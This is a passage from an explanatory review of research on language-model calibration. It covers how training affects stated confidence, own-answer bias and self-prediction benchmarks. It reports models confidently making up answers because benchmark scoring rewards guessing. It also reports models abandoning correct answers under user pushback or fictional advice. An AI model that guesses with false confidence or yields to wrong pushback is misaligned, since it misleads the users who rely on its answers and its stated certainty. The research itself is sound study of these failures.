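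The probe results support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and probes with perpendicular directions can still make similar predictions if the activations along those directions vary together. A small cosine between them is therefore weak evidence that stated confidence does not depend on the model's likely accuracy. The low AUROC of stated confidence in small models is more direct evidence. The probe also has an advantage over the model, because the researchers fitted it using the answer key.

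It is unclear whether larger models have the same problem. In the trivia test, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash gave their answers and confidence together, the condition in which Miao and Ungar found the two signals opposed. The models' stated confidence still predicted well which answers were right. If a similar conflict exists inside those models, it did not prevent useful estimates on easy questions.

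## What does training do to a model's calibration?

Learning to predict text tends to give a base model well-calibrated probabilities. Post-training often worsens this calibration, but how much depends on the kind of training and on which of the model's probabilities one measures.

### Why predicting text favors calibration

Training a base model reduces its loss, which is the logarithmic score. This score is proper, meaning that no set of probabilities has a lower expected loss than the true frequencies.

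A real model falls well short of that ideal, yet it can still be calibrated, because some errors are much easier to remove than others. Suppose that on a large group of questions, a model gives its favorite answer a probability of 0.7, and the favorite is right 60% of the time. The model may have no way to tell which questions it gets wrong. But if it lowered the favorite to 0.6 every time and raised the alternatives from 0.3 to 0.4 in total, its average loss would change by

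0.6 × ln(0.7/0.6) − 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023

The loss falls even though the model has learned nothing new about any of the questions. Training makes many small changes that lower the loss, so we would expect it to remove a gap this easy to correct.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument with a single scaling factor. The probabilities of all texts that the model rates above some fixed threshold are multiplied by a factor s, and then all probabilities are rescaled to total 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss has the same size as the gap between the total probability the model gives those texts and their share of real text. Unless the gap is zero, a slightly different s would lower the loss. A zero gap is a weak form of calibration, since a model that treats every possible text as equally likely also has one.

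Both versions concern agreement with the training text, not with the facts.

### From tokens to meanings

The training loss treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as two different texts. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether base models are nevertheless calibrated over the meanings of their answers. They sampled 50 replies to each question from the model's unaltered probabilities. A second language model reduced each reply to a short answer and grouped matching answers, except on most of the math problems, where a simple program could extract the result. The model's confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, and the model is scored as correct if that group's answer is correct.

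Their explanation of why this number should be calibrated has three steps. First, they prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction like the one from 0.7 to 0.6 would lower its loss. Second, they assume that training removes any such gap that the model could easily learn to correct. Some related theorems make this assumption plausible.

The third step is that a model can easily make a correction only if it can already predict what share of its replies will give each answer. It writes one token at a time, so to make all the "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust its first token, before the wording is settled. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a limited version of this step, in which a small addition to the network is enough to make the correction if the model can compute those shares at every point in its reply. The model does not have to identify the correct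 river to predict that it would name the Loire in 60% of its replies and the Rhône in 40%.

This explanation applies to base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training with a different kind of loss. It also fails when a model works through a hard problem in writing (chain-of-thought reasoning), because the model usually cannot predict its answer until it has done the work.

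Nakkiran and colleagues checked these predictions in more than 650 experiments, on models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions and two of mathematical ones. Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated. Among these, small models did about as well as large ones, whereas Kadavath and colleagues saw calibration improve with size on multiple-choice questions. Many of the post-trained versions were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

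Base models that reasoned step by step on math problems were also poorly calibrated, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 attempts, which served as the measure of confidence, was well below 100%.

The researchers also tested the condition their theory depends on. They trained small add-ons for base models of five sizes to predict the distribution of each model's own answers from the question alone. The models whose add-ons learned to do this well were also better calibrated. This is the most specific evidence for their explanation, though it comes from one model family and one set of grade-school problems.

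Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to find out which part of post-training harms calibration. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example replies with the same loss as pretraining. The third had gone through SFT and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor whichever of two replies people or another model preferred. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated, as the theory implies. In their 2025 abstract, they attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning". They changed this to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the ICLR 2026 abstract. The new phrase covers DPO, but it is too broad because it also covers SFT, and their SFT model was better calibrated than the DPO one.

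They do not expect the theory to hold on TruthfulQA, with its questions about common misconceptions. Nor does the theory cover stated confidence.

### Before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts compare GPT-4's probabilities for the options A, B, C and D with how often those options were right. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably worse afterward. (Reinforcement learning has a model produce answers and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.)

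The charts show one model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Wagner and Abend's coin argument makes the result unsurprising for a model whose training rewards the best answer. The model might still be able to report its uncertainty if asked.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on five chatbots tuned with human feedback. Most of the chatbots' developers did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated an answer's probability from its frequency in ten samples. They compared the ECE of this sampled frequency with that of the confidence the model stated along with its answer.

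| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

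Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though it was still very poor on TruthfulQA. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each usually lowered the error further, and cut GPT-4's error on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, from 0.201 to 0.056. Asking the model to reason before it answered did not help.

The advantage of stated confidence was mainly in calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured the accuracy of only the most confident answers, averaged over all possible cutoffs. On trivia, sampled frequency did better than stated confidence on this measure for GPT-4, Claude 1 and Llama 2.

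Xie, Liu and Yao (2026, *Know When You're Wrong*) tried to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training by training Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, in three ways on the same data. They measured confidence by the token probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, by a version of P(True). The table shows averages over seven tasks.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
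|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO make models overconfident. But their starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and another round slightly lowered its ECE, which they attribute to higher accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that SFT can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning damaged it. The repair may also be narrower than it looks, because the training data covered the same seven tasks and included practice at judging answers.

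The difference matters for software that relies on these probabilities. Xie and colleagues had a program look up information whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the lookup rate from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the confidence values were close to 0 or 1. With the SFT version, the rate rose from 2% to 84%, so the operator could choose how cautious to be.

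However, SFT can sometimes harm calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores with six models and three datasets, and found that a single pass through the training data could considerably change the quality of a score. Which score was best also varied with the length of training. SFT trains the model to match the training examples, which doesn't guarantee calibration on the test questions when the examples are few or unlike those questions.

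### The incentive to guess

A calibrated base model will still make things up. Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but its probabilities would then no longer match the text it learned from.

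Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, a model that guesses a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than one that admits it doesn't know.

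They propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)
= [p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t] / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives 2), and 9 points for 0.9. Most benchmarks now have no penalty, which corresponds to t = 0. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a new test for made-up answers would have little influence alongside many established ones that reward guessing.

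The algebra is sound, but it concerns the choice between answering and abstaining. If only right answers earn points, a model could guess every time and add that it is 30% sure without losing points. The argument therefore explains why models guess when unsure better than it explains why they state overconfident probabilities.

It is also unclear how much benchmark scoring affects what developers train for. Kalai and colleagues support that link with a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment in which new scoring changed a model's behavior. Developers can penalize made-up answers in training however public benchmarks score them, and the paper cites research in which post-training reduced some kinds of false statement.

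Another difficulty is that the rule only helps a model that can estimate p accurately. Suppose a model is 95% sure of answers that are right half the time. At a threshold of 0.9, it will answer and lose an average of 4 points per question (0.5 − 0.5 × 9). The models that Barkan and colleagues offered paid jobs failed in this way.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats all errors as equally bad, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten. They also acknowledge that it leaves out ways of expressing doubt other than "I don't know", such as hedging or asking the user a question.

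### Rewards for right answers

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this training can concentrate most of a model's probability on a single output. Several recent papers assume that such training causes overconfidence. One of them, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), holds that calibration has to be trained for separately. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration.

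The measurements are more mixed. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong rewards on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then asked the model for its confidence on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The last column of the table gives the ECE of a model with the same accuracy that always claims to be 100% sure.

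| Questions | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | After reward training | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Six other sets | Base | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Six other sets | After reward training | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Calibration error fell on HotpotQA, which the model had trained on, and rose on other questions. Both changes are consistent with the trained model reporting full confidence in every answer. Training made more of its HotpotQA answers correct, which lowers the error from full confidence, but accuracy elsewhere barely changed. The AUROC of the trained model's stated confidence was 0.50, no better than chance, though the base model's was only 0.54. In a second experiment, which trained on math problems, ECE also fell on math, from 0.39 to 0.26, and rose on other questions, from 0.45 to 0.49.

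The trained model still had some information about its own accuracy. The average token probability of its answers on HotpotQA predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.72, even though these probabilities were far too high overall. Right-or-wrong rewards don't depend on the model's stated confidence, and Damani and colleagues got much better calibration by including it in the reward.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the effect also depends on when one measures confidence. They trained three versions of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same math problems. The first learned by SFT from a stronger model's correct solutions. The second learned by distillation, in which the stronger model's probabilities guide each token of the student's own attempts. The third learned from right-or-wrong rewards. They measured confidence by how sharply the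 model's probabilities favored a few next tokens.

They checked whether this confidence, measured before any reasoning, was higher on problems the model later solved. To test confidence measured after reasoning, they took many attempts at each problem and compared the most common answer overall with the most common answer among the 10% most confident attempts.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts (%) | Accuracy, most confident 10% (%) |
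|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |

Before reasoning, the reward-trained model was more confident on the problems it would fail than on those it would solve. Yet it was the only trained version whose confidence in finished attempts helped identify the right answers. The low AUROC before reasoning may simply be because the confidence measure at that point depends only on the first token of the reply, which has more to do with how to begin a solution than with whether it will succeed.

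Two of the four benchmarks in these averages have only 30 problems each, but the pattern also holds on the largest, which has 500. There, selecting confident attempts raised the reward-trained model's accuracy from 83.2% to 86.7% and lowered the accuracy of the other two trained versions. Li and colleagues call this calibration, but they measured discrimination, so their results don't contradict the overconfidence that Damani and colleagues found.

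### Longer reasoning

Reward training and long reasoning usually come together, but they may have opposite effects on stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The table shows two pairs, each with the chat model first. NonambigQA is a set of factual questions with a single clear answer.

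| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.517 | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.491 | 0.195 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.640 | 0.246 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.570 | 0.209 |

Both reasoning models got fewer questions right on NonambigQA, so higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement in calibration there. The chat version of Qwen put more than 80% of its trivia answers in the two groups centered on 85% and 95% confidence, while the reasoning version used a wider range of confidence levels.

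The models in these pairs differ in training as well as in how long they reason. R1-Distill, for example, learned by SFT from another model's written reasoning, not directly from rewards. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Yoon and colleagues cut it off at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning models reasoned for longer, but not for the chat models. The reasoning models' calibration got worse when the researchers removed the passages in which a model considered alternatives or backtracked. Chat models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason in this way. These results are good evidence that the reasoning itself improves calibration.

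Simply telling a model to think about its uncertainty improves calibration less. When Damani and colleagues tried this with their reward-trained model, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other questions.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports the opposite result for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had to predict how certain experts had rated various scientific statements. As the limit on its reasoning rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its average overconfidence on statements from the UN's climate panel rose from 6% to 21.3%. On a second set, based on cancer-risk assessments, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

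This test compares the model's ratings with the experts' and does not measure the model's confidence in its own answers. An expert panel may rate a true statement "medium confidence" because the evidence is still thin, and a model that rates it higher has misjudged the evidence. Longer reasoning could therefore worsen a model's judgment of scientific evidence while improving its judgment of its own trivia answers. The increases also came within the first few hundred tokens of a range that extended to 24,576, so they show the effect of allowing a little reasoning more than the effect of very long reasoning.

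## Does a model rate an answer differently because it gave the answer itself?

When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is of an answer it gave, that answer is already in the conversation the model processes before giving a number. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, models were more confident in an answer that appeared as their own earlier reply than in the same answer from another source. It is less clear which kinds of confidence this affects, and few of the experiments test why it happens.

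### Showing or hiding the first answer

People who reconsider a choice remember making it, but researchers can delete a model's answer from the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used this to measure what seeing the answer does to a model. Their main subject was Google's Gemma 3 12B. It first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second message then asked for a final answer, and the researchers varied three things:

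- The conversation either showed the model's first answer or had "xx" in its place.
- Another language model, the adviser, agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no advice.
- The message put the adviser's accuracy at anything from 50%, which is chance, to 100%.

The adviser did not exist. The researchers made up its answers, which let them run each of 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations.

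The researchers measured confidence by the token probability of the letter "a" or "b", so the model never had to state a number. They corrected the raw probabilities, which were too extreme, by dividing the log odds by 3.3, the value that gave the lowest ECE on a separate set of questions. This turns a raw probability of 0.999 into 0.89.

Across all kinds of advice, Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The table breaks these averages down. The 12% is derived from the other figures in its column rather than reported.

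| Advice | Changed, first answer hidden (%) | Changed, first answer visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12 | 0 |
| Agrees | near 0 | 0 |
| Disagrees | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Average | 32.5 | 13.1 |

When its first answer was visible, Gemma changed it only if the advice contradicted it, and usually kept it even then. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after the human tendency to rate an option more highly because one chose it. Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was also 0.21 higher when that answer was visible. In the cases without advice, Gemma had received no new information about the city, so the difference must have come from seeing the answer.

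Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias. o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, changed its answer 42.6% of the time when that answer was hidden and 18.1% of the time when it was visible, so training to reason at length had not removed the bias. In 2026, Kumaran and colleagues published a later version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which reported the same two main findings, the bias toward a visible answer and an excessive reaction to contrary advice. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) also reported such a bias, in separate experiments. The bias varied greatly in size with the wording of the prompt and how much earlier context the model kept, and it may be weaker in larger models.

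### How far advice should move a model

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal observer, which starts from the model's initial confidence and updates it by Bayes' rule. If the initial confidence is c and the adviser is right with probability a, then after the adviser disagrees, the confidence should be

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

For example, if a model gives its answer an 80% chance of being right and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should drop to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63%. If the adviser agrees, it should rise to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06) = 90%.

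When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence updates were about 1.1 times the ideal size after agreement but averaged 2.6 times the ideal size after disagreement. In the example, an update that large would lower the model's confidence from 80% to 37%, and it would give up an answer it should keep.

By the formula, an ideal observer switches only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence exceeded 77% with a 50%-accurate adviser, 92% with a 60%-accurate one, and 96% with a 70%-accurate one. So it often abandoned an answer it rated at 70% because of an adviser that the prompt described as no better than chance.

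The next table shows how far the final confidence in the first answer lay above or below the ideal, averaged over questions. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| None | Visible | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Visible | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
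| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagrees | Visible | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

When the adviser disagreed with a visible answer, the Gemma models' confidence was close to the ideal, but only because the two errors largely canceled out. GPT-4o reacted more strongly to disagreement and changed 83.8% of its visible answers.

In the first row, where the models were shown neither their answer nor any advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence stayed almost exactly the same, so the 0.21 in the second row can be attributed to showing the model its answer. GPT-4o lost confidence in the same situation and changed 35.2% of its answers, perhaps because it was invited to reconsider. Part of GPT-4o's gap between hidden and visible answers therefore comes from a loss of confidence when the answer is hidden.

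The ideal observer also treats the adviser's mistakes as independent of the model's own. According to the prompt, the adviser had trained on the same data, so the two models would probably share some mistakes. Agreement between them should therefore count for less than it does in the formula, and even Gemma's modest reaction to agreement may have been too large.

### Whose answer is it?

A model might keep its first answer because it copies the last answer it saw. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its actual answers. It was evidently still processing the question, though it kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

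The bias might also arise because text in the prompt outweighs facts the model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the prompt along with the first answer. The bias was about as large as before. Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 17.2% of the time when it was visible.

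In the most important control, the second message attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with the final answer differing from the first in 31.3% of hidden cases and 33.2% of visible ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favors an answer only if it gave that answer itself. However, the control also changed the information about reliability. The new message described the other model's accuracy as unknown, whereas the original message didn't comment on the reliability of the model's own answers.

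In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They tested six chat models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on all four options of each question in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The models were more confident in answers in their own turn, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages, and 27 when they chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The stated percentages differed by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2 showed differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures.

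Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's own turn, depending on how the researchers asked, and to between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message. Answers in the user's message had better calibration scores because their totals were less inflated. This doesn't show that the models judged the user's answers more carefully, since three-quarters of the answers were wrong and lowering confidence in every answer would therefore improve ECE.

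The researchers wrote these options into the model's turn, and the models had not picked most of them themselves. This suggests that an answer's position in the conversation can raise confidence whether or not the model would have given it. Wording may have contributed too, because the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The effect also appeared on questions without listed options. On grade-school math problems, the average differences ranged from 10 to 20 points.

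These experiments mainly concern how high the ratings are. Research from 2026 on self-attribution also found that models' ratings of their own code separate correct code from incorrect code less well when the code is presented as their own turn in the conversation.

### Four signals in one conversation

If a visible answer makes a model more confident, one might expect confidence to grow each time the model repeats itself. Whether it does depends on the signal. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked several small and medium-sized models short factual questions and followed up each answer with one of several messages. The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions. Tran tracked four signals:

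- stated confidence
- likelihood, the average token probability of the answer (a geometric mean)
- a linear probe for whether the first answer was right, fitted once and then left unchanged
- P(True), read from the output layer

The table shows the average change in each signal from the first answer to the second.

| The user's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
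| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees and asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Objects and offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Objects and offers the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

When the user asked again or agreed, Qwen nearly always repeated its answer. The repeated answers had a higher likelihood, but P(True) hardly changed and stated confidence fell. Researchers measuring only likelihood and researchers measuring only stated confidence would therefore disagree about whether repetition makes the model more confident.

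P(True) responded mainly to contradiction. When the user suggested a wrong answer and the model abandoned its right one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. When the user supplied the right answer, P(True) rose a lot on some questions and fell a lot on others, so the average change was only −0.003.

When the user asked again and the model stuck to a wrong answer, the probe's output still rose by 0.38, or by 0.32 on questions that Tran had not used to fit the probe. So a probe that at first predicted correctness came to reflect whether the model kept its answer. After the user objected and offered a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

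Only Qwen2.5-7B showed the exact pattern. On unseen questions, the probe result also held for Llama-3-8B but not for four other models, and only Qwen2.5-7B consistently lowered its stated confidence. In the other models, the signals still conflicted with one another.

Tran's experiment has no condition in which the first answer is hidden, so it tests the effect of repetition and pushback, not the effect of having given the answer. Its results on pushback agree with those of Kumaran and colleagues. When the user wrote only "I think that's wrong", Qwen corrected 12 of its errors but abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers. Asking again without pushback corrected no errors, and starting a new conversation did not correct those that remained after a second request.

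### Confidence that ignores the answer

ADVICE, by Seo and colleagues, argues that a model's stated confidence often doesn't depend on the answer it has given. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites this result and reports something similar inside the network. It traces much of the excess in stated confidence to a small group of components, which were largely the same across datasets within each model. When the researchers substituted a different answer, these components responded to the answer the model was now committed to, largely regardless of whether it was right.

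Even if a model's confidence doesn't depend on what an answer says, it can still depend on where the answer comes from, which is compatible with an own-answer effect. For example, a model might give 60% to every answer in a user's message and 80% to every answer in its own turn, whether right or wrong.

The results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues look rather like this. The model rated the same answer to the same question higher when it appeared in the model's own turn, so confidence cannot depend on the question alone. But the ratings of correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily, as one would expect if Seo and colleagues are right. The main experiment by Kumaran and colleagues isn't affected, because it used token probabilities, which the model assigns separately to each option.

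*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that stated confidence may reflect how committed a model is to an answer. According to Tran's summary, models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. If stated confidence does reflect commitment, that would help explain why it rises when the conversation shows the model already giving that answer.

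### Why would a model's own words raise its confidence?

Familiarity is one possible reason, but it explains little here. A model tends to write words to which it gives a high probability. If models rate unsurprising text higher, they will rate their own text higher even when nothing indicates who wrote it. This could matter when a model grades essays by several writers. In the city experiment, however, the visible answer was a single letter, and the bias disappeared when the message attributed that letter to another model. Tran's results also count against familiarity, because repetition made answers more likely without raising P(True). Familiarity could still play a part if an answer is more predictable in the model's own turn than in a user's message, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not measure.

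A simpler explanation is that models keep a conversation consistent. Someone who writes "My answer is b" seldom writes "My final answer is a" a few lines later, so a model that predicts text should predict another "b". The higher token probability would then reflect how people talk and have nothing to do with latitudes. Wagner and Abend draw a similar distinction between completing a text and reporting a chance. This would explain why attributing the answer to another model removed the bias, since people have less reason to stand by someone else's answer. It fits the rating experiment less directly, because there the models judged an answer and did not have to repeat it, though people also tend to express confidence in what they have just said. The tendency toward consistency also cannot be very strong, given how often the models gave way to a fictional adviser.

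The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a third explanation in *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, which is that models treat their own text as evidence from a reliable source. In training, a model reads text that people wrote, and each sentence may contain facts it hasn't learned. If a physics professor names the standard method in her field, the model should predict that the rest of the text will agree, and should also assign the claim a high probability of being true. The model therefore learns to update on whatever it reads. It keeps doing this when it generates text, even though any claim there that it hadn't already learned is one it made up.

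Post-training would make this worse because it teaches the model to write like an ideal expert, who is rarely wrong and so rarely has to retract anything. The post argues that models will not learn to admit confusion unless developers train them to, and that this training is hard because the people writing the examples would have to know both what is true and what the model knows.

The mistake amounts to counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a model gives "b" a probability of 0.76 and then picks "b" at random in accordance with that probability. The pick tells it nothing new, so its confidence should stay at 0.76. If it instead treats the answer as a report from an independent source that is right 76% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

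0.76 × 0.76 / (0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24) = 0.91

Gemma answered about 76% of the latitude questions correctly, and a visible answer raised its confidence by 0.21. Starting from 0.76, a rise that large would be correct if an independent source with about 91% accuracy had agreed with the answer. This comparison is rough because Gemma's confidence varied from question to question.

The post offers an argument without data, but some later results fit it. Attributing the answer to a model of unknown accuracy removed the bias, as expected if the bias came from trust in the source. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as reliable because it would not have given one in which it had low confidence. On the other hand, a model that treats its earlier text as an expert's should not defer so readily to an adviser that does no better than chance.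 Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may teach models to defer to others, and that this tendency operates alongside the bias toward their own answers.

A model is sometimes right to treat its own text as evidence, as the post acknowledges. When it works through a long multiplication in writing, for example, the intermediate results contain work it had not done before, and it should rely on them. A reader commented that o1, in a published example of its reasoning, broke off a statement when it noticed it had not yet worked out the fact it needed. But o1-preview stuck to visible answers much as the other models did, so being able to backtrack while reasoning does not seem to prevent the bias once the answer is in the conversation.

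The evidence so far suggests that familiarity isn't the main cause of the bias, but it doesn't distinguish between a tendency to keep conversations consistent and trust in a reliable source. Telling a model how often its earlier answers were right could separate the two. If the bias comes from trust, it should shrink when the model is told that only 55% of those answers were right, whereas a bias that comes from consistency should change much less. Base models could also help identify the cause. If training to write like an expert causes the bias, a base model that continues the same conversation should show a smaller bias than the chat model built on it.

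## Can a model say how likely it was to produce an output, and why it did?

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write a function that finds how deeply the parentheses in a string are nested, and to estimate how likely its code was to call any of 30 common built-in functions. Claude put the chance at 0.92, reasoning that programmers almost always use max() to keep track of the greatest depth. But when it wrote the code five times, only one version called max(). The other four compared the numbers by hand, an alternative Claude had mentioned but treated as rare.

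Researchers can check a prediction like this by running the model several times and counting how often the output has the predicted feature. They ask about a feature because any exact program would have a tiny probability. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate. At most one of five programs would call a built-in function about 19% of the time if that rate were 0.5, but only about 0.02% of the time if it were 0.92. Claude's estimate was very probably too high, although Zeng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure.

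### A test of self-prediction

Zeng and colleagues use the term self-modeling for a model's ability to answer questions about its own behavior. Their benchmark has nine main tasks, built on existing test sets of math problems, programming exercises, potentially harmful requests, and questions that can reveal social bias.

| Question to the model | Answer | What the researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
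| Will this edit to the prompt change your answer? | Yes or no | The most common answer before and after the edit |
| How likely is the edit to change your answer? | Probability | How often answers to the two versions differ |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | Choice | The edit that changes the most answers |
| Which of three parts of the prompt affects your answer most? | Choice | The part whose removal changes the most answers |
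| How likely is a certain feature to appear in your output? | Probability | The share of outputs that have it |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | Probability | The share of correct answers |
| What confidence did you give earlier? | Probability | The average confidence it gave |
| What will you write? | Text | What it writes |
| What edit would change your answer? | Text | Whether the edit does so |

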